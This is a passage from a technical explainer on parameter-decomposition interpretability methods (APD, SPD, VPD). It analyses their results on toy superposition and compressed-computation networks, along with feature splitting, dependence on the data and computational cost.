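The faithfulness loss doesn't prevent this, because it only constrains the sum of the components. For example, in a pentagon with columns of length 1, a tenth of column 1 could move into the component for column 3. The smaller APD model used $p=1$, for which the penalty is the sum of the singular values. The move lowers the penalty on component 1 from 1 to 0.9 and raises the penalty on component 3 from 1 to about 1.06. The rise is smaller because columns 1 and 3 lie partly along the same line, which keeps component 3 close to rank one. APD applies the penalty only to active components, and the two features are equally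 common, so the average penalty falls. The components still add up to $W$ exactly, and only the minimality loss opposes the move.

Bushnaq and colleagues also describe this conflict in their paper on SPD. If every component points in the right direction but is too short, the components can't add up to the target's weights, so other components have to compensate. The simplicity and faithfulness losses therefore work against each other, which makes the correct solution harder to reach.

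Braun and colleagues suspect that interference also contributes in this model. In the example with features 1 and 3, the target model gives feature 2 an output of 0.447. If APD selects only the components for columns 1 and 3, it can reduce the error by putting a little of column 2 into them. The faithfulness loss then removes the same amount from the component that should hold all of column 2. Over many inputs, each component picks up small pieces of the others' columns and loses some of its own.

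The choice of $k$ may have added to this in the larger model. Its inputs contain two features on average, but APD kept an average of only one component per input. Features too weak to produce any output don't need a component. But unless about half of the features are that weak, some inputs lacked a component they needed, and training would have pushed the selected components to compensate. In the smaller model, $k$ was closer to the number of components needed. Inputs contain 0.25 features on average, of which about 0.2 are strong enough to produce an output in the pentagon that Chen and colleagues describe, and $k$ was 0.211.

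SPD has almost no shrinkage, with length ratios of 0.993 and 1.010. It builds the matrix from rank-one pieces, so it doesn't need a penalty on rank. Its sparsity penalty applies to the learned importance of each piece, and making a piece smaller doesn't directly reduce that penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues started the smaller model with 20 pieces. Five came to match the five columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. They report that the result was the same with different random seeds and took less tuning than APD.

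This is good evidence that shrinkage comes from the method and not from the toy model, because SPD faced the same kind of interference. It is weaker evidence that the rank penalty in particular causes it, since SPD also dropped top-k selection and gradient attributions. The two APD runs don't settle that question either. The larger model's components shrank less, even though its coefficients were higher for both the rank penalty (20, against 0.7) and minimality (10, against 1). That is consistent with interference contributing to the shrinkage, although coefficients aren't directly comparable between networks of different sizes.

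### Five components from a matrix of rank two

The singular value decomposition can't recover the five columns, because its output directions must be perpendicular and a plane has room for only two. In the regular pentagon, it doesn't even determine which two. Both singular values equal $\sqrt{2.5\times1.447}\approx1.90$, so any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane gives a valid decomposition. If one of them points along column 1, the pieces respond to the five features in proportion to

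$$(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)\quad\text{and}\quad(0,\ 0.95,\ 0.59,\ -0.59,\ -0.95).$$

Feature 1 then needs only the first piece, but each of the other four features needs both. For most rotations of the pair, all five features need both pieces, so neither piece can be switched off.

APD can find five components because it doesn't require them to be perpendicular. Five rank-one matrices can add up to a matrix of rank two if their output directions all lie in the same plane. Five components are also well within the limit on mechanisms set by the number of parameters, since a 2-by-5 matrix has ten entries and up to ten such matrices can be linearly independent.

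The bottleneck has only two dimensions. Each component $W_ce_c^\top$ reads feature $c$ and writes it to the bottleneck along the direction $W_c$. The five components therefore give an overcomplete set of directions, meaning more directions than dimensions. A sparse autoencoder trained on the bottleneck activations would look for such a set. APD obtains it as a by-product of splitting the weights, and also identifies the input feature that uses each direction. In the larger model, the components give 40 directions in 10 dimensions.

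Braun and colleagues expect a similar pattern in other networks. A piece of a weight matrix affects the output only if its input direction overlaps with the activations that reach it and its output direction overlaps with the gradients from the output. APD's components should therefore align with activations on the input side and gradients on the output side, and exclude directions that carry no activations or that nothing later in the network uses.

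The close match between components and features also limits what we can learn about mechanisms from the test. Filan objected that the experiment seemed to be about how a network represents its inputs, whereas APD is meant to find the steps of a computation, and a single feature might need several steps. Sharkey shared the concern, but said he and his coauthors had wanted to start with simple cases where representations and mechanisms coincide, because the right answer is easier to know there. He suggested adding a rotation in the middle of the bottleneck that every input would pass through and that would belong to no particular feature.

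## Test on networks that compute more functions than they have neurons

The toy model of superposition only stores features and reads them back out. To test APD on something closer to a computation, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a nonlinear function to each of 100 inputs, a task they called compressed computation. If each function is one mechanism, APD should find 100 parameter components, even though there are too few neurons for each function to have its own.

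### The task and the baseline

Each input is a list of 100 numbers. Each number is zero with probability 0.99 and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1, so an input contains one active feature on average. The correct output is

$$y_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i),$$

which doubles positive numbers and copies negative ones.

A fixed embedding matrix $W_E$ gives each feature a random direction of length 1 in a residual stream of 1,000 numbers. One layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from the stream and adds its result back in. The transpose of the embedding matrix then turns the stream into 100 outputs:

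$$\hat y=W_E^\top W_E\,x+W_E^\top W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}W_E\,x).$$

The first term nearly copies the input because random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with dot products of around 0.03. The neurons therefore have to compute the 100 ReLUs. APD decomposes only the neurons' weights, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$.

The obvious solution gives each of the first 50 functions its own neuron and ignores the other 50. On inputs where a feature is active, leaving out its function costs an average squared error of

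$$\frac12\int_0^1x^2\,dx=\frac16\approx0.167,$$

since the ReLU of a negative number is zero anyway. With half the functions missing, this baseline has an error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network's error is about 0.06, which suggests that it computes more functions than it has neurons. Braun and colleagues chose a residual stream of 1,000 numbers because the network beat the baseline at that width. Narrower streams caused more interference and worse results.

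Sharkey explained to Filan that such a network might spread each function over several neurons, with little overlap between the neurons of any two functions. If two active functions share a neuron, their signals add up there and the output overshoots, so computing the extra functions causes interference. This explanation relies on few features being active at once, but Sharkey wasn't sure how much the network depended on that. He and his coauthors had suspected that it depended less on sparsity than expected. They chose a new name partly to avoid equating their network with the "computation in superposition" that Elhage and colleagues had described.

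When only feature 42 is active, at strength 1, the network outputs about 1.6 for it instead of 2, and the results for other features are similar. Braun and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the squared-error loss, because scaling the output up to 2 would also scale up the errors in other outputs. They write that the other 99 outputs are "close to 1.0", which is almost certainly a misprint for 0. The correct values are 0, so 99 outputs of 1.0 would have a total squared error of 99, while the network would have an error of only about 1.1 with all its neurons removed.

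### How the components compare with the target

To see which neurons compute function $i$, Braun and colleagues multiply two numbers for each neuron: the weight with which it reads feature $i$ and the weight with which it writes to output $i$. In matrix form, these neuron contributions are

$$(W_E^\top W_{\text{out}})_{i,:}\odot(W_{\text{in}}W_E)_{:,i},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A neuron that reads the feature with weight 0.5 and writes to the output with weight 0.4 contributes 0.2. If the feature is active alone at strength 1, the contributions of the neurons that read it positively add up to the layer's share of the output. For feature 42 this should be about 0.6, since the residual stream already supplies about 1.

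APD started with 130 components, because some components "die" in training, after which no input activates them. It ended with about one component per function. Each function has a component that uses the same neurons as the target model, in similar proportions. Braun and colleagues did not expect a perfect match, because the target's contributions can include interference from other functions, which a single component probably leaves out. The components also show shrinkage, which the researchers attribute largely to APD having to keep too many components active.

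Neuron contributions can miss differences between a component and the target. They cover only the path from a feature to its own output, so they don't measure a component's effect on the other 99 outputs. They would also still match if a component read a feature twice as strongly as the target does and wrote half as strongly.

### Ablating half of the components

Braun and colleagues also ablated a random half of the components and compared the network's whole output with the target model's. They kept the components that belong to the active features in "scrubbed" runs and ablated them along with others in "anti-scrubbed" runs. If each function has its own component, scrubbed runs should stay close to the target and anti-scrubbed runs should lose the active functions.

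That is mostly what happened. When only feature 42 was active, scrubbing changed the outputs only slightly and kept their shape. Across the training data, scrubbing did not raise the error much, but anti-scrubbing raised it a lot.

This test is closer to the strict definition of an inactive component than APD's training, which only covers the case where all unselected components are off. Removing random halves is a good way to find pairs of components that cancel, because about half of the runs remove exactly one of the two. It is less effective at finding larger harmful combinations, because the chance that a run removes ten particular components together is less than one in a thousand.

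In both kinds of run, the errors formed two peaks instead of one. Braun and colleagues concluded that the decomposition was flawed because some components partly represent a second function. Suppose the component for feature 7 also holds part of function 42. When feature 42 is active, a scrubbed run keeps 42's own component but has about an even chance of removing 7's. If it does, part of function 42 is lost and the error is high; otherwise the error is low. An anti-scrubbed run removes 42's own component, and the error is lower if 7's component happens to remain.

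### How many components to keep

Whether functions share components depends on $k$, the average number of components that APD keeps per input. Setting $k=1$ matches the average of one active feature per input, but the number of active features in a batch of 256 inputs varies around a mean of 256 with a standard deviation of about 16. Nearly half of all batches therefore contain more active features than the 256 components APD can keep. Putting two functions into one component lowers the error on these batches but raises the simplicity loss.

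Braun and colleagues avoided this by setting $k$ to 1.28, which allows 328 active components in a batch of 256 inputs. This is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean number of features, so very few batches need more. Most need fewer, and APD uses the remainder by spreading some functions over several components.

They showed this by running the finished decomposition on inputs with a single active feature. With the usual selection at $k=1.28$, the error was low for every function. When they activated exactly one component per input, a noticeable share of functions had large errors. These tended to be the functions for which APD normally activated more components. Training with $k=1$ reduced the number of split functions but increased the number of components that fully represented two functions.

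The value 1.28 may have been higher than necessary. Braun and colleagues justify it for batches of 256 inputs, but they list a batch size of 2,048 in their training settings. The number of features varies proportionally less in larger batches, so a $k$ of 1.10 would have left the same margin of 4.5 standard deviations. At 1.28, a typical batch of 2,048 has about 570 unneeded places.

In a two-layer version of the network, Braun and colleagues largely removed the dilemma by forcing each component to have rank one in every weight matrix. A component that fully represents two of these functions needs a rank above one, so the constraint prevents merging and makes a smaller $k$ safe. The splitting almost disappeared, even with $k$ at 1.28.

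### Two and three layers

The two-layer network has the same task and the same total of 50 neurons, 25 in each layer. It is the paper's main test of whether APD can find a mechanism that spans layers, since the rank penalty slightly favours keeping a mechanism in one layer. APD started with 200 components, to allow for 100 to die, and trained for 10,000 steps instead of 40,000.

The method again found components that each matched a single function, and these used neurons in both layers. The half-ablation test also gave similar results. But the decomposition had more imperfections than with one layer. In particular, more components represented two functions.

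Bushnaq and colleagues report in their SPD paper that APD worked poorly on networks with more than two layers because it was so sensitive to its settings. SPD succeeded on a three-layer network that computed 102 functions with 17 neurons in each layer. It found 102 pieces on the input side, each spread over all three layers. However, SPD's results on the deeper networks depended on the random seed, and its neuron contributions in the two-layer network were slightly too large, for reasons Bushnaq and colleagues don't understand.

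### Whether the output matrix splits

SPD also decomposed the output matrix differently from APD. Both methods split the input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 pieces, one for each feature. APD split the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 pieces too, so that each component reads one feature and writes mainly to the corresponding output. SPD split it into only 50 rank-one pieces, many of which were needed when a single feature was active.

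Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 pieces as one rank-50 component that passes on whatever the neurons compute. In the deeper networks, SPD found a single output component that spanned all the layers. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which result to expect, but they concluded that APD's split was a mistake.

A network with two functions and one neuron shows why the input and output matrices might decompose differently. Suppose the neuron reads both features with weight 1 and writes to both outputs with weight 0.5. The input weights (1, 1) split into (1, 0) and (0, 1), and when only one feature is active, only one of these pieces matters. But the neuron's signal passes through both output weights whichever feature is active, so if two components each hold half of those weights, neither can produce the full output alone.

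A similar limit applies to 100 functions and 50 neurons. Let $h_i$ be the list of neuron outputs when only feature $i$ is active. Suppose that 100 rank-one pieces add up to $W_{\text{out}}$, and that piece $i$ alone turns $h_i$ into a fraction $f_i$ of the correct result. Piece $i$ then has the form $W_{\text{out}}h_iv_i^\top$, with $f_i=v_i^\top h_i$. If the 50 columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are independent,

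$$\sum_i W_{\text{out}}h_iv_i^\top=W_{\text{out}}\;\Rightarrow\;\sum_i h_iv_i^\top=I_{50}\;\Rightarrow\;\sum_i f_i=50 .$$

The last step adds up the diagonal entries on both sides. The 100 fractions therefore average one half, so the pieces can't all be enough by themselves. APD can partly avoid this problem because its components may have a higher rank and several can be active at once. The input matrix doesn't have this problem because the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for 100 nearly perpendicular directions.

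Bushnaq and colleagues blame APD's split on a poor choice of $k$, but $k$ may have been large enough. About 63% of inputs contain an active feature. If each of these inputs needed the output component, plus one component for every active feature, the average would be about 1.63 components per input, more than the 1.28 that APD kept. But half of the active features are negative, and the ReLU of a negative number is zero. If those features need no components, the average falls to about 0.89, which is below 1.28.

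The penalty on rank may also be responsible. In the description-length formula, with 8 bits per attribution, a rank-50 component adds at least 400 bits to the description of every input that uses it, while a component with rank one in both matrices adds only about 23. APD's loss therefore penalizes a single output component even when $k$ allows one, and the rank-one constraint rules it out. If SPD's decomposition is right, the constraint made APD's results tidier by excluding the correct decomposition of the output matrix.

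SPD's answer depends on its settings too. When the penalty on importance was too strong, SPD also split the output matrix into about one piece per feature, but then it reproduced the target model's output poorly. When the penalty was too weak, several pieces of the input matrix were active for the same feature. The poor reproduction is a reason to reject the strong penalty even without knowing the right answer in advance, so SPD's result seems better supported than APD's.

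The number of pieces SPD started with doesn't explain why it found 100 in the input matrix. It started with 100 per matrix in the one-layer network, but with 400 and 500 in the deeper networks, where it still found 100 and 102.

Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that SPD's neuron contributions match the target's more closely than APD's do. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculate SPD's contributions by combining each piece of the input matrix with the whole output matrix, whereas an APD component has to supply both the input and output weights itself.

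### What the target network had learned

A more basic problem is that the network may not compute more functions than it has neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the network beats the baseline for another reason. Heimersheim, one of APD's developers, co-wrote the paper.

Their argument starts from the residual stream, which copies the input only approximately because the embedding directions aren't exactly perpendicular. The neurons therefore have to correct the copy as well as compute the ReLUs. Their combined output should be

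$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-W_E^\top W_E .$$

The mixing matrix $M$ has zeros on its diagonal and entries of around 0.03 elsewhere, so it adds a little of each input to every other output.

Bhagat and colleagues found that this extra work lowers the error. They trained 50 neurons directly on the combined target and varied $M$. The network beat the baseline on sparse inputs when $M$ was the mixing matrix from the embedding or a random matrix, but not when $M=0$, which leaves only the 100 ReLUs.

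When a network trained with mixing continued training with $M=0$, its error immediately returned to the baseline's level. This suggests that the mixing does more than help training find a good solution that the network could then keep without it. The error also depended on the standard deviation of the random entries in $M$, falling as it rose from 0 to about 0.03 and then increasing again.

The network with two functions and one neuron shows how mixing can help. Suppose exactly one feature is active, at strength 1 or −1. The neuron can serve only the first function, or it can serve both at partial strength. A mixing of 0.2 means that each correct output also includes 0.2 times the other input. With the best possible output weights, the average squared errors are:

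| | Neuron serves one function | Neuron serves both |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mixing of 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Without mixing, sharing the neuron does not reduce the error. If the first feature is at strength 1, the outputs are 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 0. With mixing, the correct outputs are 1 and 0.2, so part of the unwanted second output becomes correct. For strengths spread evenly between −1 and 1, all these errors are a third as large, so 0.25 becomes 0.083, the same as the baseline, and 0.18 becomes 0.06. The trained network's error is also 0.06, but only by coincidence, because 0.2 is an arbitrary choice. Negative mixing would not help in this way, but a network with 100 functions can use combinations of features with positive mixing.

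The weights that Bhagat and colleagues examined fit this explanation. An eigenvector of $M$ is a direction that $M$ only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which $M$ scales it. The directions that the neurons read and write lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. The product of the input and output matrices preserves about 50 directions and strongly weakens the rest.

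Bhagat and colleagues also built a set of weights without training, by factorising $M$ into two matrices, one of which has no negative entries. These weights beat the baseline for a range of mixing sizes, but they didn't match the trained network's error, and fewer of their entries were close to zero. The trained network's exact mechanism is therefore still partly unexplained, though the experiments with $M=0$ are strong evidence that its advantage comes from the mixing.

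The choice of width probably hid the problem. At a width of 1,000, the entries of $M$ are typically about $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.032$ in size, close to the value at which Bhagat and colleagues found the lowest error. At a width of 100, they would be about 0.1, too large to help as much. By choosing a width at which the network beat the baseline, Braun and colleagues probably also chose a favourable amount of mixing.

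The same work helps explain the earlier uncertainty about sparsity. Networks trained on sparse inputs, where each feature is active at most about 5% of the time, represent all 100 functions at around 70% of full strength. Networks trained with features active at least 20% of the time dedicate one neuron to each of about 50 functions and add a constant offset to the remaining outputs. Both kinds beat the baseline on inputs like those they were trained on. Braun and colleagues had evaluated each network only at its own training sparsity, so the two solutions could look like one that hardly depended on sparsity.

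All this considerably weakens the APD test. The target network does use several neurons for each feature, and APD found those connections. But the test can't show that APD separates more functions than a network has neurons, because without the mixing such a network does no better than one that computes 50 functions and ignores the rest. It is also unclear whether "compute the ReLU of input 42" describes a real step in the network's algorithm, since the neurons use part of their capacity to reproduce $M$.

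Even the clean split of the input matrix is less impressive than it looks. When features are sparse and their directions are nearly perpendicular, only the weights that read the active features matter on any one input. Almost any such network should therefore split into one piece per feature, whether or not it computes in superposition.

### A better target for the test

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network that probably does what Braun and colleagues intended. They removed the residual connection, which makes $M$ zero, and minimized the fourth power of the error instead of its square.

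The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily, so one error of 1 counts as much as sixteen errors of 0.5. In the one-neuron example without mixing, the average fourth-power error is 0.25 if the neuron is used for one function and 0.0625 if it is used for both. Sharing the neuron is therefore better under this measure, whereas it made no difference under squared error.

Their network also has 50 neurons and 100 functions, with two active features per input on average. When they trained it on squared error, it learned only half of the functions. When they raised the error to a higher power instead, it learned all 100 about equally well at every power they tried, from 2.5 to 8. The baseline's fourth-power loss is about 28 times that of the network trained on the fourth power.

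Each feature in this network activates a particular set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. To test whether these sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation strengths produced by one feature and placed them on the neurons of another feature whose set was the same size. In every case, the network's largest output was for the second feature. Replacing the weights with a simple formula that uses the sets and three adjustable numbers raised the loss by only 13%.

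Two other works that discuss the dispute accept this account of the new network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, considers the mechanism well supported within the network tested. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes the network as computing in superposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on this network. They understand it in much more detail than anyone understood the original network, which makes it a better test. But its 100 functions still pass through only 50 neurons, so its output matrix can't be split into 100 rank-one pieces that are each enough for one function. For the test to be fair, the definition of the correct decomposition would have to allow for this.

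## Feature splitting and the test with an identity layer

If an output matrix works as a whole, APD should represent it as one component, however many components are available. Braun and colleagues had made this argument for linear layers in general and presented it as an advantage over sparse dictionaries, which suffer from feature splitting.

### How larger dictionaries split features

Feature splitting happens when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations and several narrower directions replace a broad one. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a direction for base64, a way of writing data as text, which splits into directions for the digits, the letters and the ASCII characters in base64. Some of the extra directions in a larger dictionary stand for new concepts, but perhaps not most. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka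 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary's size, only a third of its directions represented new concepts, and the others covered old concepts more sparsely.

The finer directions might reflect real distinctions in the network, but according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the training objective can favour a split even if the process that generated the data had no finer levels. The survey found no study establishing that the split directions reported in GPT-2 Small have distinct causal roles.

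Feature splitting is easiest to see in a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Each of its units, called latents, detects one input direction and writes one output direction. Suppose a layer copies two numbers unchanged, and the transcoder can use only one latent at a time. With eight latents spaced evenly around the circle, an input can be 22.5 degrees from the nearest one, giving an error of up to 38% of the input's length. With 64 latents, the largest error is 5%. Adding evenly spaced latents always reduces the largest error, even though the layer only copies its input. It also makes the description of the layer longer. With 64 latents before the layer and 64 after it, there are 4,096 possible connections between them, while the layer has four weights.

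### The argument from a linear map

Braun and colleagues consider a hidden layer that applies a $d$-dimensional linear map to language-model data. They argue that APD's losses are lowest when a single $d$-dimensional component performs the map, because extra components would stop the sum from matching the original weights. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Nearly every input uses all $d$ ranks of the map.
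2. The components add up to the map.
3. Removing any combination of inactive components leaves the output unchanged.
4. The losses favour one component of rank $d$ over $d$ components of rank one.

The copying layer shows what the sum contributes. Suppose APD tries to imitate the transcoder with eight rank-one components, each of which copies inputs along its own direction $u_i$. (The directions need to cover only half the circle, since a component that copies an input also copies its negative.) If the directions have length 1 and are evenly spaced, then

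$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}u_iu_i^\top=4I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which copies its input. The sum is four times too large. Dividing every component by four corrects it, but each component alone then returns only a quarter of its input. This is the same counting problem that prevented 100 self-sufficient pieces from adding up to the rank-50 output matrix.

But the sum alone doesn't rule out splitting. If the eight components stay at full size and a ninth, $-3I$, is added, the nine add up to $I$. One of the first eight is still enough for any input along its direction. The strict definition of inactivity excludes this solution, because removing only the ninth component makes the output four times too large. In its reply to a reader, Apollo Research cited this definition as the reason to expect no feature splitting in APD.

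As in the earlier example with one weight, APD's gradient attributions would reveal this particular trick, at least if the copied numbers are the network's output. The ninth component has the largest attribution but gives the wrong answer when it runs alone.

The premise about ranks depends on the data. If every input to the copying layer lay along one of two perpendicular axes, two rank-one components would add up to the layer and only one would be needed for each input. The argument therefore applies to inputs that mix the dimensions, as language-model activations presumably do.

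The last premise, that one large component is better than $d$ small ones, holds for the description-length formula, because merging pieces that are always active together saves indices. But APD's practical loss doesn't count indices. If $k$ is large enough for all $d$ pieces to be active, they can reproduce the output with the same rank penalty as the merged component. The argument therefore depends on a condition that Apollo Research's version includes, "provided it's tuned right".

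### A definition of a feature

Braun and colleagues use the same reasoning to propose defining a feature as a property of the input that activates particular mechanisms. They were dissatisfied with three older definitions. If any function of the input can be a feature, "cat OR car" is as good a feature as "cat". If features must be interpretable, the definition excludes concepts that people don't yet understand. And if a feature is whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, the definition explains one network by referring to another, and may not fit features with several dimensions.

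Whether "cat OR car" counts as a feature under the new definition depends on the network's weights. Suppose one rank-one component handles cats, another handles cars, and they write to different output directions. Each is active on 100 inputs, with no overlap. With 100 components and 8 bits per attribution, describing them separately takes about 2,900 bits, while describing a merged rank-two component takes about 4,500. APD should therefore keep them apart, making "cat" and "car" the features rather than "cat OR car".

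Suppose an early neuron responds to both cats and cars, and later weights act on its output. Those weights receive the same signal in both cases, so they can't be separated into a cat part and a car part. "Cat OR car" is then a feature of this network, an exception that Braun and colleagues allow for.

The definition depends on how simplicity is measured, and using rank leaves an intermediate case undecided. If the cat piece and the car piece write to the same output direction, merging them doesn't raise the rank, so the formula doesn't determine whether the network has two features or one.

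Some mechanisms have no corresponding feature. For example, a linear map that every input uses isn't activated by any particular property of the input. Braun and colleagues therefore describe components as steps in the network's algorithm, and Sharkey told Filan that only some of them are natural to call features.

### Adding a step that every feature uses

Filan objected that the original experiments were more about representation than computation, and the objection applied to both kinds of toy model. In each, the expected answer was one component per input feature, so a method that only sorted weights by feature would have passed, even if it could not identify a step that all the features share.

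Sharkey shared the worry and had suggested adding an identity matrix or a rotation in the middle of the toy model of superposition. Sharkey thought the team had tried this but couldn't remember whether it had worked.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the experiment in their paper on SPD, using the identity matrix. Their network is

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I\,Wx+b),$$

where $W$ squeezes the features into the bottleneck as before. The extra matrix doesn't change what the network computes, but the method now has to decompose it too, and every feature passes through it.

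The tempting wrong answer is to split the identity by feature. With five features in two dimensions, five rank-one pieces that add up to the identity can each pass on only two fifths of their feature's signal on average. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the average is a quarter. The right answer is to split $W$ into one piece per feature and the identity into as many rank-one pieces as it has dimensions, nearly all of them in use whenever a feature is present. SPD found this answer in both sizes:

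| Network | Pieces of $W$ | Pieces of the identity | Cosine similarity for $W$ | Length ratio for $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In the smaller network, SPD had 20 pieces available for $W$, and the unneeded ones shrank to almost nothing, as did the surplus pieces for the identity. APD failed to find the right decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues call the new networks "unmanageably difficult" to decompose correctly with APD, but report no settings or scores for these attempts.

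SPD's success supports the central claim of the linear-map argument, that a method doesn't use spare capacity to split a linear map if it requires the pieces to add up to the weights and tests them under partial ablation. The experiment doesn't test whether the losses would merge the pieces into one $d$-dimensional component, because SPD's pieces always have rank one and Bushnaq and colleagues grouped them by hand, knowing the right answer. They say that similar arguments apply to nonlinear layers, but this experiment covers only a linear layer.

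The argument is about where the losses are lowest, so APD's failure to get there in training doesn't refute it. But in practice, APD couldn't handle the paper's main example of its advantage over dictionaries. A poor choice of $k$ is one possible cause. In the smaller network, the correct decomposition uses about 0.25 feature components per input, plus the identity component on the 23% of inputs that contain a feature. The total of about 0.48 is more than twice the $k$ of 0.211 that had worked without the identity. A $k$ that is too small would push APD to pack parts of the identity into the feature components. But $k$ is an obvious setting to adjust, and without details of the failed runs, one can't rule out the attributions or the rank penalty as causes.

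### Whether a language model's weights keep splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues ran a broader test in their 2026 language-model paper. They used VPD, the successor to SPD, with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times as many rank-one pieces as in their main decomposition, a range of about 19,000 to 156,000. They counted a piece as used if it was active at least once per million tokens (the short units of text that a language model reads). The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. In transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, and a separate geometric check indicated that the larger transcoders were splitting features.

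This is fairly strong evidence, especially since VPD penalizes frequently used pieces, which should favor splitting them. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD. Still, a stable count isn't necessarily correct. Some pieces seemed to have two unrelated functions, so VPD may have split too little. The decomposition also broke down under the strongest adversarial ablations, so the condition meant to prevent splitting was only partly met.

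### Dependence on the range of inputs

Even a perfect decomposition describes the network only on the inputs used to produce it. For example, APD should merge the steering wheel and the speedometer of Filan's car if it is given only driving data.

Filan's solution was to take the car to a mechanic, who could put it on a treadmill and check the speedometer without using the steering wheel. Suppose each part is rank-one, with 100 components and 8 bits per attribution as before, and the data contain 100 moments of ordinary driving. The merged description stays shorter until there are about 42 tests of the speedometer alone and 42 of the steering alone. Such unusual inputs must be common enough to outweigh the bits that merging saves on all the others.

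How the identity layer decomposes also depends on the data. It forms one mechanism because the features point in many directions, and data that used only one axis at a time would split it. Under Braun and colleagues' definition, features depend on the data too, because a property of the input can activate a mechanism only if the data have separated that mechanism from the rest.

At the extreme, a network may use all its mechanisms on every input. Sharkey thought this might be true of small networks trained on modular addition or group multiplication, which researchers have partly reverse engineered by other means. APD would then return the whole network as a single component. Sharkey accepted this, arguing that some networks can't be decomposed further and that these networks differ from the language models people mainly want to understand. But APD could then fail to explain some of the networks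 whose algorithms researchers understand best.

Sharkey regarded some dependence on the data as unavoidable, because what a network does depends on its inputs. Ideally, decomposing a large language model would give the same components whether it was done on the training data, a scrambled version of that data, or a large enough subset of it. Sharkey expected the components to differ if the data were chosen adversarially enough.

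## Cost in memory and computation, and sensitivity to settings

Nobody can make that comparison with APD, because it can't handle models anywhere near the size of large language models. Braun and colleagues describe APD as suitable only for toy models, because it needs too much computation and is too sensitive to its settings. Sharkey told Filan that the team first wanted a method that worked and that they found theoretically satisfying, and planned to make it more efficient afterwards.

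### Memory

Every component has an entry for every weight that APD decomposes, so $C$ components take $C$ times as much memory as those weights. The one-layer network that computes 100 functions has 100,000 such weights. With 130 components, APD trained about 13 million numbers, which take only about 50 megabytes at four bytes each. Storing the components as columns times rows takes slightly more, because a 50-by-1,000 matrix of full rank needs 50 column-row pairs of 1,050 numbers each, or 52,500 numbers instead of 50,000.

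Larger networks probably need more components as well as longer ones. The number of mechanisms can't be much larger than the number of weights, $N$. In the worst case that Braun and colleagues mention, APD would need $N$ components with $N$ entries each, or $N^2$ numbers. For the one-layer network, that would be 10 billion numbers instead of 13 million.

Sharkey called $N^2$ a pessimistic upper bound, and later work supports this. In their 2026 language-model paper, Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 weight matrices, with about 28 million weights in total, into 38,912 rank-one pieces. If each piece were a full APD component, the decomposition would require storing 1.1 trillion numbers, or 4.4 terabytes. The $N^2$ bound is about 700 times larger, but 1.1 trillion is still far too many for a model that is tiny by current standards.

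APD also needs spare components, because some die in training. Filan guessed that this meant something like twice as many components as mechanisms, not 100 times as many, and Sharkey expected the same. The experiments used 50 components for 40 mechanisms, and 130 or 200 components for 100 mechanisms. Spares therefore add little memory and computation compared with making every component as large as the network.

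### One backward pass per output

Each training step takes one backward pass per output to compute the attributions, and one more to train the components. Sharkey described a step as two forward passes and two backward passes, which counts all the attribution passes as one. The one-layer network has 100 outputs, so its attributions took 100 backward passes per step, or four million over 40,000 steps, each on a whole batch.

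A language model outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary. The model in the 2026 paper has 50,277 tokens, so APD would need about 50,000 backward passes per step even for the outputs at a single position in the text. If ordinary training of such a model took a day, and a backward pass took twice as long as a forward pass, the same number of steps with APD's attributions would take about 90 years. Including all 512 positions in a text would raise the number of outputs to nearly 26 million.

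The sparse forward pass also takes a lot of computation. Each input uses its own selection of components, so the inputs in a batch can't share one weight matrix. One workaround is to apply every component to every input and discard the results of the inactive ones. With 130 full-rank components, that takes more than 130 times as many multiplications as the target model's own matrices.

### Ways to lower the cost

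Braun and colleagues expected that versions needing less memory and computation were possible. Their most convincing suggestion is to restrict the components' rank. Theories of computation in superposition imply that a network can hold many mechanisms only if most of them have low rank or occupy few layers. In the earlier example, a network 1,000 neurons wide holds about 2,000 circuits that are each 10 neurons wide. A circuit's share of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has rank 10 at most, so it can be stored as 20,000 numbers instead of a million. Storing all 2,000 shares then takes 40 times as much memory as the matrix, instead of 2,000 times.

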